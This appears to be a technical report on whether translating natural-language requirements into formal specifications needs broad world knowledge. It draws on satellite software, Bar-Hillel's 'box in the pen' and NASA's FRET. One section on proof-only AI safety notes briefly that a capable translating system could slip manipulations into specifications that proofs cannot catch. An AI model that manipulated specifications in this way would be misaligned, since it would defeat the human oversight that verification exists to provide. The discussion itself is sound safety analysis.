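# Does translating informal requirements into formal specifications require a general world model?

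## What is translated, and what a general world model would be

Engineers usually describe what a system must do in ordinary language. Programs that check systems mathematically need that description in a formal language, which has exact grammar and meaning. A theorem prover searches for a proof of a formal statement, and a model checker searches a system's possible runs for one that violates it. Before either can start, a person or program has to translate the requirements, and people disagree about how much the translator has to know about the world to do it well.

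Take a requirement from the control software of a satellite, slightly reworded. If the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds while the craft is in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must immediately switch to the star tracker. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements*, give this formal version:

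`G((subMode = INM ∧ flagBD = FALSE ∧ deTCount > 12.8) → flagSTS = TRUE)`

Read aloud: at every moment, if the navigation mode is inertial, the BeiDou flag is false and the timer stands above 12.8, then the star tracker flag is true. They set it against the kind of formula that an earlier tool, NL2SPEC, produces from the text alone:

`G((a ∧ b) → F c)`

At every moment, if a and b hold, then c holds at that moment or some later one. Both formulas are well formed. If the computer waits ten minutes before it switches, a model checker would correctly report a violation of the first formula but not the second. The checker doesn't take the English sentence as input, so however powerful it is, it can't show that the second formula has lost the word "immediately".

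Even the better formula depends on a choice about timing, since Ma and colleagues take "immediate" to mean the same control step. For another requirement in the same family of software, where the system "switches from" one mode to another, they want the change in the next step. An engineer who knows how the control cycle runs can defend either choice, but a prover cannot assess them.

### Faithful translation

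An informal requirement states in ordinary language what a system must bring about or avoid. A formal specification is a statement in a language with exact syntax and meaning, and a machine can check a system against it. Autoformalization is the automatic translation of natural-language text into a formal language.

The term "autoformalization" comes from mathematics. Szegedy (2020), in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence*, expected the task to demand strong automated reasoning as well as language processing. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, found that language models already translated 25.3% of a set of competition problems perfectly. Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, reviewed 81 papers and widened the term to cover any target language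 that supports formal reasoning. Their definition distinguishes the equivalence criterion, which defines what it means for a text and a formula to have the same meaning, from the validation criterion, a computable test used in its place. The test can only approximate equivalence, because the text's meaning is informal.

A formal specification is faithful when it means what the writer of the informal text intended. A formal statement can be well formed and provable but still mean something other than what the mathematician wrote, and *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the term in its title for this case. A faithful translation also preserves any errors in the source, and *FaithformBench* (2026) counts it as a failure when a translator turns an incorrect statement into a true one. The intention can be hard to recover from the words, because even mathematical statements take part of their meaning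 from the surrounding material and from unstated conventions (Feng, Mao and colleagues, *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, 2026).

### Linear temporal logic and Lean

The satellite formula is in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, basic symbols that are true or false in each state. *A11yLTLNav* (2026) illustrates the idea with a stoplight that alternates red, green, red, green for ever. Four operators do the temporal work:

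- G p ("always"): p holds now and in every later state. On the stoplight, G red is false.
- F p ("eventually"): p holds now or in some later state. F green is true.
- X p ("next"): p holds in the next state. Starting from red, X green is true.
- p U q ("until"): q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that. Starting from red, red U green is true.

An LTL formula refers to the world only through its atomic propositions. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) gives "The robot is at a safe distance from a human" as an example. LTL treats this proposition as simply true or false, so what distance counts as safe has to come from elsewhere. Grounding means linking a word or phrase in the requirement to the symbol or system signal it stands for, such as linking "BeiDou signal" to `flagBD` in the satellite case.

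Lean is a proof assistant. It consists of a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and a small program, the kernel, that checks every proof. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* state that "provable is not faithful", because the kernel certifies that a proof establishes the statement as written, but not that the statement is what anybody meant.

### Complete texts and incomplete intentions

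Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, distinguishes two tasks that are both called "translation into a formal language". Autoformalization, in his narrower sense, starts from a complete text and aims for full fidelity to it. Intent formalization starts from an inherently incomplete request and aims for checkable statements of what the user wants, if necessary only for the points most open to misreading.

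Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user expects [1, 2, 3, 4], keeping one copy of each number. Another expects [1, 3, 4], removing every number that occurs more than once. Both readings can be formalized exactly, and the request doesn't specify which one is meant. He concludes that the user is the only oracle for the correctness of a specification.

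Formalizing a complete text requires knowing what its words mean in their setting, while formalizing an incomplete intent may require a fact about one person's wishes, which isn't general knowledge. A translator broadly familiar with programmers could guess which reading of "remove duplicates" is more likely, but a quite narrow system could find out by asking. Engineering requirements seem to fall between the two. The satellite sentence is incomplete on its own because it never mentions `flagBD` or `deTCount`. When read with the interface table from the same document, it is nearly complete, and what remains unclear is mostly the meaning of "immediate".

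### Three things called a world model

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the meaning of "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, and three uses of the term cause confusion here.

In this report, a general world model means broad, open-ended knowledge of language, physical things and people, held by one system and usable in subjects not fixed in advance. Zhu similarly takes "world" to mean knowledge useful across diverse environments and tasks, rather than a model of one narrowly specified system. Large language models are the obvious candidates. Their training text is full of events, actions and consequences, and Zhu suggests that learning to predict it may produce an implicit representation of the world.

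A domain model is a bounded, written description of the terms, signals and physical assumptions of one application area. Ma and colleagues built one as a data dictionary, in which "sun" and "sunlight" both lead to the variable `flagSP`. Engineers can read it through and correct it.

The third use comes from AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a "world model" as an explicit mathematical description of how an AI system affects its surroundings. A verifier uses this description, which need not be complete. It is closer to a domain model than to whatever a language model has learned.

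There is also a theorem that looks as if it settled the matter. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to reach a varied enough set of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Their world model is an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, on all goals of up to n successive steps. Then its behaviour alone determines an estimate of P whose error is at most

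√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The error bound is 0.1 for a transition with probability one half, an agent with δ = 0 and goals of 51 steps. But the theorem is about agents that steer an environment, whereas a translator only has to produce a formula. The theorem also assumes that the goals are already written in LTL, so the translation is done before the agent starts. The model the agent must contain covers one fixed environment and could be as narrow as a domain model. The same paper proves that no informative estimate can be extracted from agents that optimize only the immediate next state. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes the assumptions about what the agent can observe, but it is still about agents pursuing goals.

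### Three claims, and what would count as evidence

"Translation requires a general world model" bundles together claims of different strength:

1. The weak claim: knowledge of the world has to enter the translation somewhere.
2. The middle claim: that knowledge has to be inside the translating system, so that documents or people cannot supply it.
3. The strong claim: that knowledge has to be general, so that no bounded domain model will do.

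Answering yes to the whole question means accepting both the middle and strong claims, but the strong claim could be true while the middle claim is false. People are a source of general knowledge, so this could happen if a narrow translator worked well by consulting them whenever its dictionary lacked an entry, and only then.

One example is enough to support the weak claim that translation sometimes requires knowledge missing from the requirement's text. The satellite sentence is such an example, because its correct formula depends on a fact the sentence doesn't state. Not every input requires such knowledge. Ma and colleagues quote the test sentence "If a holds then c is true until b" from earlier work, and a few rules of English grammar are enough to translate it into a → (c U b).

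If a narrow translator did as well as a broad one when given the right documents, that would be evidence against the middle claim. This is hard to test. The system of Ma and colleagues, for example, takes its aerospace facts from interface tables and engineers, and its last step applies fixed rules, but in between a general language model rewrites each sentence into a template. A good score from such a system shows that documents can supply the aerospace facts, but not that the model didn't also use its own broad knowledge. Errors that persist with every relevant document attached, and disappear when a more broadly trained system does the work, would support the middle claim.

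The strong claim becomes more plausible if requirements in a single field keep turning up whose correct reading depends on facts nobody would have thought to list in a dictionary, and less plausible if the dictionary stops growing or grows only from the project's own documents. Ma and colleagues built their dictionary from eight earlier projects and had to add to it for a ninth, but the additions came from the ninth project's own interface tables. This counts against the strong claim, but only for one kind of software, which they stress has a regular, mode-driven structure.

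General language models can do a large part of the translation. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six off-the-shelf models on 15 requirements, with two worked examples and no dictionary. The best model, GPT 5.2, produced a correct formula on 83% of single attempts. The test did not cover the whole job, because the models made up their own atomic propositions and never had to match them to a real system's signals. It also does not show whether a model has to be general to succeed, since that would require testing a narrower one on the same requirements.

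### Why the answer matters for proof-only AI

A proof-only AI does nothing but search for proofs of formal statements it is given. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system close to this, AlphaProof, which learned to prove theorems in Lean.

Such a system is attractive for safety because nobody has to trust it. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that proofs take little computation to check. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, had earlier connected theorem proving with work on "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions. In the strictest arrangement, people fix the statement beforehand, the system returns a proof, and a simple checker reduces the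 proof to a yes or a no, so a hostile system has almost no way to influence anyone.

A theorem prover needs a formal statement to start from, and that statement has to come from outside the prover. *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026) makes this point against people who would put theorem proving first. It argues that the bottleneck in hardware verification is writing the specifications, since mature tools handle most of the proving. AlphaProof itself depended on translation. Its developers trained it on about 80 million Lean statements, which a system built on the general language model Gemini had produced from about a million problems in prose.

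If only the weak claim is true, engineers with a good dictionary can write the specifications for their fields, and proof-only AI keeps most of its appeal there. If the middle and strong claims are also true, translation needs the general system that people hoped to do without. That system's mistakes, or its manipulations if it is capable of them, then end up in the specification, where a proof gives no protection against them. For example, the navigation computer that waits ten minutes would have a valid proof that it satisfies the wrong formula.

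General language models are already in wide use, so using one as a translator may well add little danger if people already trust it with such work. But the argument for proof-only AI is about systems too capable to be trusted. For those systems, this reasoning holds only if some weaker, trusted translator is good enough.

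## Deciding what the words of a requirement refer to

To translate a requirement, someone first has to decide what its words refer to, as with "BeiDou signal" and `flagBD` in the satellite example. The question of how much knowledge this grounding step takes came up in the 1950s, when researchers first tried to make computers translate between human languages.

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, the philosopher and logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960) argued that a computer working alone would not match a qualified human translator in the foreseeable future, because it lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. He saw a similar obstacle to using formal logic. Nirenburg (1996), in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, quotes his view that an argument made in ordinary language must be restated in a standardized form before formal logic can evaluate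 it. Bar-Hillel thought logicians had made incredible progress on the logic, but that this would help little until somebody made progress on the restating. According to Nirenburg, he believed nobody knew how to automate the restating because it would require knowledge of the world.

### "The box was in the pen"

In Bar-Hillel's example, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumes that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing a choice. Bar-Hillel claims that "no existing or imaginable program" could make a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

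His argument has five premises:

1. A translator has to choose between the two meanings. This choice comes before translation proper, so it doesn't matter what the target language is.
2. Neither the grammar nor the surrounding words settle the choice.
3. A human reader settles it by knowing the relative sizes of things. A toy box fits into a playpen and doesn't fit into a writing pen.
4. Computers don't have this knowledge, and no existing dictionary or program provides it.
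5. Nobody can fill the gap in general, because other sentences depend on other facts and there is no end to the facts.

The premise about surrounding words was the controversial one at the time. Warren Weaver's 1949 memorandum, which had launched much of the field, proposed that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because the author wrote the text for them. A machine without those readers' knowledge would still be unable to settle the meaning, even if it could take in a whole book. For example, the rest of a story is unlikely to give the sizes of pens and boxes, because authors rarely mention what every reader knows.

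Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded by asking why the machine couldn't have this knowledge too. He answered that it would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, and he called the idea "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them. He allowed that a machine might one day make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person.

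That last point seems stronger than the one about infinity. A machine that can infer facts doesn't have to store an infinite list of them, but it still needs some way to tell that size is what matters in this sentence, out of everything it knows about boxes and pens.

Bar-Hillel was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentence. His conclusion only requires that they occur sometimes, because he was asking whether a machine could translate as reliably as a good human translator with nobody checking its work. The same standard is reasonable for formal specifications, because if a translator grounds 999 phrases correctly and one wrongly, the wrong one may be in the requirement that keeps the satellite working.

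### The post-editor and the glossary

Bar-Hillel's practical answer was to have a human post-editor correct the style of the machine's output and settle meanings that the machine couldn't. Nirenburg quotes his further advice that the machine should show the post-editor several possible renderings and never pick one merely because it is the most frequent, "even if these frequencies can be relied upon". For requirements, a tool that followed this advice would list the two or three signals a phrase might refer to and let an engineer choose.

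He also discussed the subject-specific glossary, or "idioglossary", which other researchers were already using. In chemistry papers a given Russian word almost always has the same English rendering, so a chemistry glossary can list just that one. Bar-Hillel didn't doubt that glossaries were very effective in general, but he complained that nobody had seriously tested them, and he thought their effectiveness was itself a danger. When the Russian word occasionally means something else, the machine still prints the usual rendering. The English sentence is then wrong but sensible, so the post-editor has no reason to question it.

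So the benefits of a better glossary and of post-editing don't simply add up. The glossary leaves fewer errors for the post-editor to find, but those that remain are harder to see because the translation looks less clumsy.

Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by the number of ambiguities a method removes. A twenty-word Russian sentence can have tens of thousands of possible translations, counting every combination of choices for its words. A method that settles sixteen of the words and leaves three options for each of the other four cuts this to about eighty. He expected settling the last four to take many times the effort of the first sixteen, and to be impossible in some cases.

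### Masterman's reply

Margaret Masterman, of the Cambridge Language Research Unit, had already answered an earlier version of Bar-Hillel's argument, which circulated in February 1959. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (1959), she first objected that his example, "The box was in the pen", is unnatural. In her experience, English speakers don't understand it when they hear it. She thought he had made it by reversing an ordinary sentence, "The pen is in the box", and she searched real texts for such reversals but found none. She argued that a fair counter-example should come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and that people should be able to pass the test that the machine fails.

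In her second objection, she proposed a method for translating the sentence. She wrote a longer story around it, in the voice of a pompous child psychiatrist, in which John's mother puts his box in the play-pen and John then decides that everything belongs there. A program could list the passage's most frequent words and phrases, including "pen", "play-pen" and "in the pen", and then translate "in the pen" throughout in the sense of its first occurrence. She advised readers to "turn your machine not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist".

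This works only if the text contains the clue. The word "play-pen" never appears in Bar-Hillel's four sentences, so counting phrases doesn't help. But Masterman's method suits requirement documents much better than stories, because engineers tend to introduce each signal once, in an interface table with a name and an explanation, and then use it repeatedly. Her demand for real texts is also fair. A single clever sentence can show that a narrow system will fail somewhere, but not how often it fails on the documents people need translated.

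### What language models changed

Language models have overturned Bar-Hillel's premise that a computer can't have everyday knowledge at its disposal. Current models interpret the pen sentence correctly, although it is now a poor test because it is famous and the answer is probably in their training data. Nobody had to write the universal encyclopedia, because training on an enormous amount of text gave the models a rough substitute for it. This is close to Weaver's idea of looking at neighbouring words, except that the neighbours come from millions of other documents. One story won't mention that toys fit into playpens, but many other texts describe toys in playpens.

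A more recent test gives some indirect support. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements, two of which they had marked as ambiguous. The models translated these two correctly on 87% and 97% of first attempts. The difficulty in both was more about timing than the meaning of a word, so this is only loosely the kind of ambiguity Bar-Hillel had in mind.

The rest of his argument still holds. Somebody has to choose a meaning, and the knowledge needed to choose it often lies outside the sentence. The models fail occasionally, which is enough to support his case for the post-editor.

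Knowing what the words mean also isn't enough to tell what they refer to. One of Newcomb and Ochoa's requirements allows manual override except during "EMCON" and "HERO" conditions. They remark that the exact meaning of these acronyms doesn't matter for writing the formula. That's correct for the formula's structure, since a translator can call the two conditions `e` and `h` and get every operator right. But the acronyms matter a great deal to anyone checking a real system, who has to find out which signals `e` and `h` are.

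Models that make up their own symbols often choose poor ones. Newcomb and Ochoa counted 29 badly formulated propositions in the 450 formulas they collected, making this the second most common error after leaving out part of the requirement. Some models introduced separate symbols for "connection successful" and "connection unsuccessful", when one symbol and a "not" would have been enough. A model checker treats the two symbols as unrelated, so unless someone adds a rule to prevent it, the checker will include runs in which the connection has both succeeded and failed. Newcomb and Ochoa suggest giving the model its propositions in advance, though this means more work for the developer.

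### A glossary for satellite software

Ma and colleagues did roughly this, and their system, AeroReq2LTL, comes close to the glossary test that Bar-Hillel found missing. It also tests Nirenburg's reply to Bar-Hillel that incomplete databases of world knowledge are still useful, though he agreed that nobody could assemble a complete one.

The test document is the 38-page requirements specification for Sun Search Control Software. When a satellite has lost its orientation, this program searches for the Sun and turns the satellite towards it, so that the solar panels deliver power again. The document has 79 requirements, but three are general summaries with nothing to check, which leaves 76 to translate. Experts in aerospace and formal methods translated these independently, compared their results and agreed on reference formulas.

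To build the dictionary, the team extracted 427 requirement statements and 635 technical terms from eight earlier projects. BERT, a small language model from 2018, sorted the terms into variables, system states and operating modes. Aerospace engineers then reviewed and corrected the proposed links between terms and variables. The first version of the dictionary had 407 entries. If a new project uses a familiar term for a different variable, that project's interface table takes precedence.

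The second ingredient is a small set of sentence templates with slots for the operating mode, the condition, the component, the timing and the action. The BeiDou requirement, number 39 in the document, passes through the system in four steps:

1. The system extracts the paragraph together with the interface table of its module. The table links BeiDou availability to `flagBD`, the duration to a timer called `deTCount`, and the star tracker's status to `flagSTS`. The dictionary supplies `subMode = INM` for "inertial navigation mode".
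2. The system replaces phrases with conditions on these variables. "BeiDou signal is unavailable" becomes `flagBD = FALSE`, and the duration of more than 12.8 seconds becomes `deTCount > 12.8`.
3. A language model picks the template for a state and its response and fills the slots. The mode is `subMode = INM`, the component is the navigation computer, the timing is "immediately", and the action is `flagSTS = TRUE`.
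4. Fixed rules turn the filled template into LTL, with "immediately" read as the same control step.

The result is the formula from the satellite example. Most of the specialized knowledge in it can be traced to the table, the dictionary or the designers' rules. The language model has to identify the kind of sentence and which part of it goes into which slot.

Ma and colleagues then removed the dictionary and the templates in turn, and also tried asking the model directly for a formula. With GPT-4o, a general language model that OpenAI released in 2024, they got these results:

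| Set-up | Correct formulas (of 76) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 67 | 85% | 88% |
| Without the dictionary | 53 | 69% | 70% |
| Without the templates | 41 | 52% | 54% |
| Direct prompting | 27 | 35% | 36% |

Precision is the share of produced formulas that were correct. Recall is the share of the 76 translatable requirements that received a correct formula. The full system got nine requirements wrong and wrote formulas for the three summaries, which shouldn't have had any.

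Removing the dictionary reduced the number of correct formulas by 14, mostly through grounding errors, while removing the templates reduced it by 26, mostly through errors in timing and logical order. So in this document, the names of things were an obstacle, but a smaller one than the structure of the sentences.

The comparison between models is better evidence of where the missing knowledge has to come from. When Ma and colleagues asked for formulas directly, GPT-3.5 got 12 requirements right, DeepSeek-V3 got 15 and GPT-4o got 27. Inside the full system, which included the documents, they got 59, 64 and 67. The weakest model with the documents therefore got more than twice as many right as the best model without them, and the gap between the models shrank by about half. We would expect this if the missing knowledge were mostly local to the project, so that a more capable model couldn't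 have guessed it.

The scoring probably understates the dictionary's effect on grounding. Ma and colleagues didn't require the competing methods to use the project's variable names, and accepted a formula if it picked out the right conditions and had the right temporal structure. Some of the 27 formulas from direct prompting may therefore have needed their variable names replaced before they could run. The lenient rule also makes it hard to compare AeroReq2LTL with NL2SPEC, which got 46 right under that rule with GPT-4o. That is more than AeroReq2LTL got without its templates, so a dictionary on its own may be no better than careful prompting.

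There are other reasons for caution. All 79 requirements belong to one program, and full aerospace systems often have over a thousand. All three models are now old, and a current model would surely do better than 27 out of 76 when asked directly, so it is unclear how much of the dictionary's advantage would remain. The engineers' review of the dictionary before the test is also part of the system, and Ma and colleagues didn't test an unreviewed dictionary.

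### Similar names and wrong entries

The software has a variable `flagSP`, which is true when the satellite detects the Sun, and another variable `flagSPS`, which has a different meaning. When Ma and colleagues removed the dictionary, confusing the two was one of the typical errors. A requirement that mentions the Sun could plausibly refer to either variable, and the formula is well formed with either one.

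General knowledge is of little use here. Even complete textbook knowledge of astronomy would not let a model determine which flag a programmer assigned to the Sun sensor, but an engineer can look it up in the interface table in a few seconds. Bar-Hillel's example is almost the reverse, because every reader knows the relevant fact and nobody writes it down.

Later checks might not catch the confusion. Ma and colleagues passed their 67 correct formulas to TRACE, a tool that checks recorded runs of a program against LTL formulas, and it verified 63 of them. This shows the grounded formulas were usable, since a tool can't look up the value of a symbol `a` in a running program. But TRACE would also have accepted a formula about `flagSPS`, and would then have checked the wrong thing.

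Entries in the dictionary can be wrong too. Another requirement has the condition that the satellite's rotation stays below 0.15 degrees per second on all axes for 44.8 seconds. Ma and colleagues translate this as `dwCount > 44.8s` in their text, but their table of sample entries has the opposite, `dwCount <= 44.8s`. This may be only a slip in the illustration. If the working dictionary contained the reversed entry, formulas built from it would require a change of mode while the satellite was still settling, and would require nothing once it had been steady for long enough. Each formula would look normal, so the mistake would be as hard to see as the one Bar-Hillel worried about, where a correct entry is used in an exceptional sentence. It would also affect every requirement that used the phrase.

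Even the correct entry, `dwCount > 44.8s`, does not include the limit of 0.15 degrees per second. Presumably the program increases `dwCount` only while the rotation is slow enough. If a programmer had typed 1.5 instead of 0.15 in that part of the code, the satellite could violate the requirement and still satisfy the formula. When engineers link a long phrase to a single variable, they are trusting that the code computes the variable as described.

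### Smaller and newer models

*GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tested grounding without the general language model that AeroReq2LTL relies on. It split the job into three parts. "Lifting" marks the phrases that refer to something in the system, translation writes a formula with placeholders for them, and grounding replaces the placeholders with real symbols. For example, "Eventually pick up the package from room A" first becomes `F prop1` and then `F pick_up(package1, roomA)`.

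Small models handle all three parts, and a version of BERT does the grounding. Its input is the phrase and a list of the system's symbols, from which it chooses one. It first chooses an action, such as `pick_up`. The system's description specifies what kinds of thing that action applies to, so the program can remove everything else from the list before BERT chooses the object and the place. If the list is too long to process at once, the program splits it into pieces, has BERT choose one symbol from each, and then has it choose among those. Because the list is part of the input, engineers can use the same model on a new system by giving it that system's list.

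English and colleagues used a benchmark with three settings: traffic lights, search and rescue, and a warehouse. The warehouse was the hardest because its requirements use different words from the system. In their example, "bookbag" has to be translated to `backpack` and "shipping" to `loading_dock`. Lang2LTL, an earlier program, matches phrases to the available symbols by measuring how similar they are. In the warehouse, its formulas always had the right structure, but only 38.8% also had the right symbols. GinSign got both right in 95.0% of warehouse cases, and in 93.4% and 98.3% of cases in the other two settings.

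The small model also beat larger ones at choosing objects and places in the warehouse. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 94.2 out of 100, against 70.3 for GPT-4o. This doesn't quite show that narrow knowledge beats general knowledge, because English and colleagues had trained BERT on examples from these settings, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. When they left one setting out of the training and tested on it, the jointly trained model scored between 61 and 68 for objects and places. GPT-4o scored between 70 and 95 on the same kind of choice without training on any of the settings. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the general model did better when neither had seen examples from a setting, but some training on such examples was enough to put the small model ahead in two of the three settings.

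BERT also has some general knowledge from its earlier training on books and encyclopedia articles, but very little by current standards. It is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

No study has repeated the satellite test with 2026 models, with and without the dictionary. The closest recent evidence is from *AI-Based End-to-End Automotive Design and Software Development for SDVs* (Petrovic and Knoll, 2026), which used language models to link events in a vehicle's behaviour to its signals. A car can have thousands of signals, and Petrovic and Knoll report that models given the whole catalogue tend to invent signals or choose wrong ones. They therefore use a search step, building on *Req2Road* (2026), a pipeline that turns requirements into vehicle tests. One small model finds signals whose descriptions resemble the event, another ranks them, and the language model receives only the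 shortlist.

GPT-5 was right in 100% of cases with 20 signals from VSS, a standard vocabulary for vehicle data, and in about 90% with 50 signals. With signals from CAN-FD, a type of internal vehicle network whose signal definitions differ between vehicles, it was right in 90% of cases with 20 signals and 80% with 50. Qwen3.5, an open model that a company can run on its own machines, reached about 90% on VSS, but its accuracy dropped more steeply on CAN-FD.

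These figures are rough, since Petrovic and Knoll don't give the number of test cases or report a run without the shortlist. The models in their study also produce a mapping to signals, not a formula. But the pattern fits the satellite results. GPT-5 is far stronger than GPT-4o, yet it still did worse where the names were a manufacturer's own, and worse again when there were more names to confuse.

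### Whether the translator needs the knowledge itself

In engineering documents, grounding gives the middle claim little support. The translator of a requirement chooses from a list of a few hundred variables, each with a written description of its purpose, while Bar-Hillel's reader has to choose among everything a word could mean. Extra general knowledge helps only a little when the translator lacks that list, and even GPT-3.5 does fairly well when it has the list. Nobody has run the satellite test with a truly narrow model in place of the general one. GinSign suggests that a narrow model could work for the grounding step, but its benchmark has at most seven actions and 175 objects per setting, and none of the half-page conditions found in real documents.

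The strong claim is harder to dismiss, because general knowledge did go into AeroReq2LTL through the engineers who reviewed the dictionary. They knew what a sun sensor is and could see that two similar phrases meant different things. They wrote down the result, so the system didn't need that knowledge again for each sentence. This works as long as words keep the meanings they had when the engineers wrote the entries.

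Suppose that one requirement in a thousand uses "sunlight" to mean the heating of a panel, while the dictionary links the word to `flagSP`, the flag for detecting the Sun. The narrow system will write `flagSP`, and the formula will look fine. A person would probably notice that the sentence is about temperature. As in Bar-Hillel's chemistry example, the dictionary fails because it is bounded. No published test measures how often such errors happen. Ma and colleagues' error analysis points mainly to the choice of template, which suggests that they were rare in that document, as one would expect from software with such regular language.

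A narrow system could refer unusual cases to an engineer, but it would first have to detect them. GinSign's grounding model always picks something from its list, even if the right answer isn't there. Some warning signs are easy to detect. A program can flag a word that appears near words it has never appeared near before, much as Masterman proposed, or a phrase containing a temperature that has been linked to a true-or-false variable. These checks would probably catch the panel example, but not an exception that looks just like the normal use. To catch that, the system would need to understand what the sentence is about, and the dictionary was supposed to replace that kind of knowledge.

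## Recovering the logical and temporal structure of a requirement

Once an engineer has linked every phrase of the BeiDou requirement to the right variable, it reads roughly "while m, if a for longer than b, then c immediately". Turning that into logic still requires finding the condition that triggers the requirement, the part of the system's run in which it applies, how much of the sentence each "not" or "except" covers, and how soon the response is due. This step was the larger obstacle in the satellite test, where AeroReq2LTL lost more formulas without its sentence templates than without its dictionary.

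### Three readings of one sentence

Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, give a seven-word example: "every request is followed by a grant". Grounding is trivial here, since r can stand for a request and g for a grant. But "followed by" has at least three readings:

- The grant comes in the same step as the request: `G(r → g)`.
- The grant comes in the next step: `G(r → X g)`.
- The grant comes in the strict future, meaning any later step: `G(r → X F g)`.

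Short runs with one request, in step 1, and one grant tell them apart:

| Run | `G(r → g)` | `G(r → X g)` | `G(r → X F g)` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant in step 1 | satisfied | violated | violated |
| Grant in step 2 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Grant in step 3 | violated | violated | satisfied |

A fourth candidate, `G(r → F g)`, is probably what most people would write first. It accepts all three runs because F includes the present.

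The grammar doesn't favour any of these readings. A circuit that shares memory between two processors may have to answer a request in the same clock cycle, while a server that receives requests over a network can't. Andresel and colleagues conclude that no such translation is correct in absolute terms, because whether a reading is right depends on assumptions the writer hasn't stated.

### Property patterns

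Limiting the possible answers is one way to make this step easier. In 1999, Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett pointed out in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* that even simple requirements can be very hard to write in LTL. In their example, an elevator may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The LTL version needs five "until" operators, each nested inside the one before.

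They proposed that engineers choose from eight patterns instead. Absence means that something never happens, universality that it always holds, and existence that it happens at some point. Response means that one event always follows another, and precedence that one event never happens unless another came first. The remaining patterns count events or chain several together. The engineer also picks one of five scopes, such as the whole run, the part after some event, or the stretch between two events. The engineer then copies a ready-made formula and fills in the names.

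The request-and-grant sentence is an instance of the response pattern, which permits grants that nobody requested. An engineer who wants to exclude them has to add a precedence property.

Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields from avionics to databases, to test how widely the patterns apply. They matched 511 of them (92%) to a pattern. The most common patterns were response (245), universality (119) and absence (85), and about four in five specifications applied to the system's entire run. Slightly over half of the specifications came from the team, its collaborators and its students, but this doesn't seem to have inflated the match rate, since these failed to match a pattern more often than other people's did.

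So people who write specifications use only a few patterns, which should help a narrow translator. But Dwyer and colleagues mostly classified existing formulas, so their survey doesn't show how easily a person or a program gets from the English to the right pattern. About ten of the formulas were clearly wrong, because they either made no sense or didn't match the prose beside them.

Choosing a pattern also doesn't settle every question of timing. Eight of the specifications used a variant of the response pattern in which the response must come in the next state. A translator who correctly chooses "response" for the request-and-grant sentence must still decide whether "followed by" means in the next state or just eventually.

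### Restricted English

Restricted English leaves these decisions to the person who writes the requirement. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA tool that accepts requirements only in a restricted form of English called FRETish. A FRETish sentence has up to six fields in a fixed order: scope, condition, component, the word "shall", timing and response. One of the paper's examples is "in roll hold mode RollAutopilot shall always satisfy autopilot engaged & no other lateral mode".

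Here the scope is a mode, the condition is missing and the timing is "always". The program reduces this to the key [in, null, always], looks up the formula stored under that key and inserts the names. The result amounts to `G(rollHold → (engaged ∧ noOtherMode))`. The NASA team generated the stored formulas in advance and tested them on example runs, comparing each formula's truth value with the value a separate program computed from the definition of FRETish.

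The lookup requires no knowledge of aircraft and hardly any of English, because the writer has supplied both. But the writer has to know what the permitted words mean, and some differ only slightly. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) explains how FRETish distinguishes "upon" from "whenever". If a sensor stays above its limit for ten steps, "upon limit" triggers the response once, when the reading first crosses the limit, and "whenever limit" triggers it ten times.

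For the request-and-grant sentence, the writer picks a timing such as "immediately", "at the next timepoint" or "eventually". If the writer leaves the field blank, FRET defaults to "eventually". An engineer who forgot the word "immediately" in the satellite requirement would therefore get a formula that a ten-minute wait satisfies. But FRET also displays a diagram of the meaning and lets the engineer, who might then notice the mistake, try example runs.

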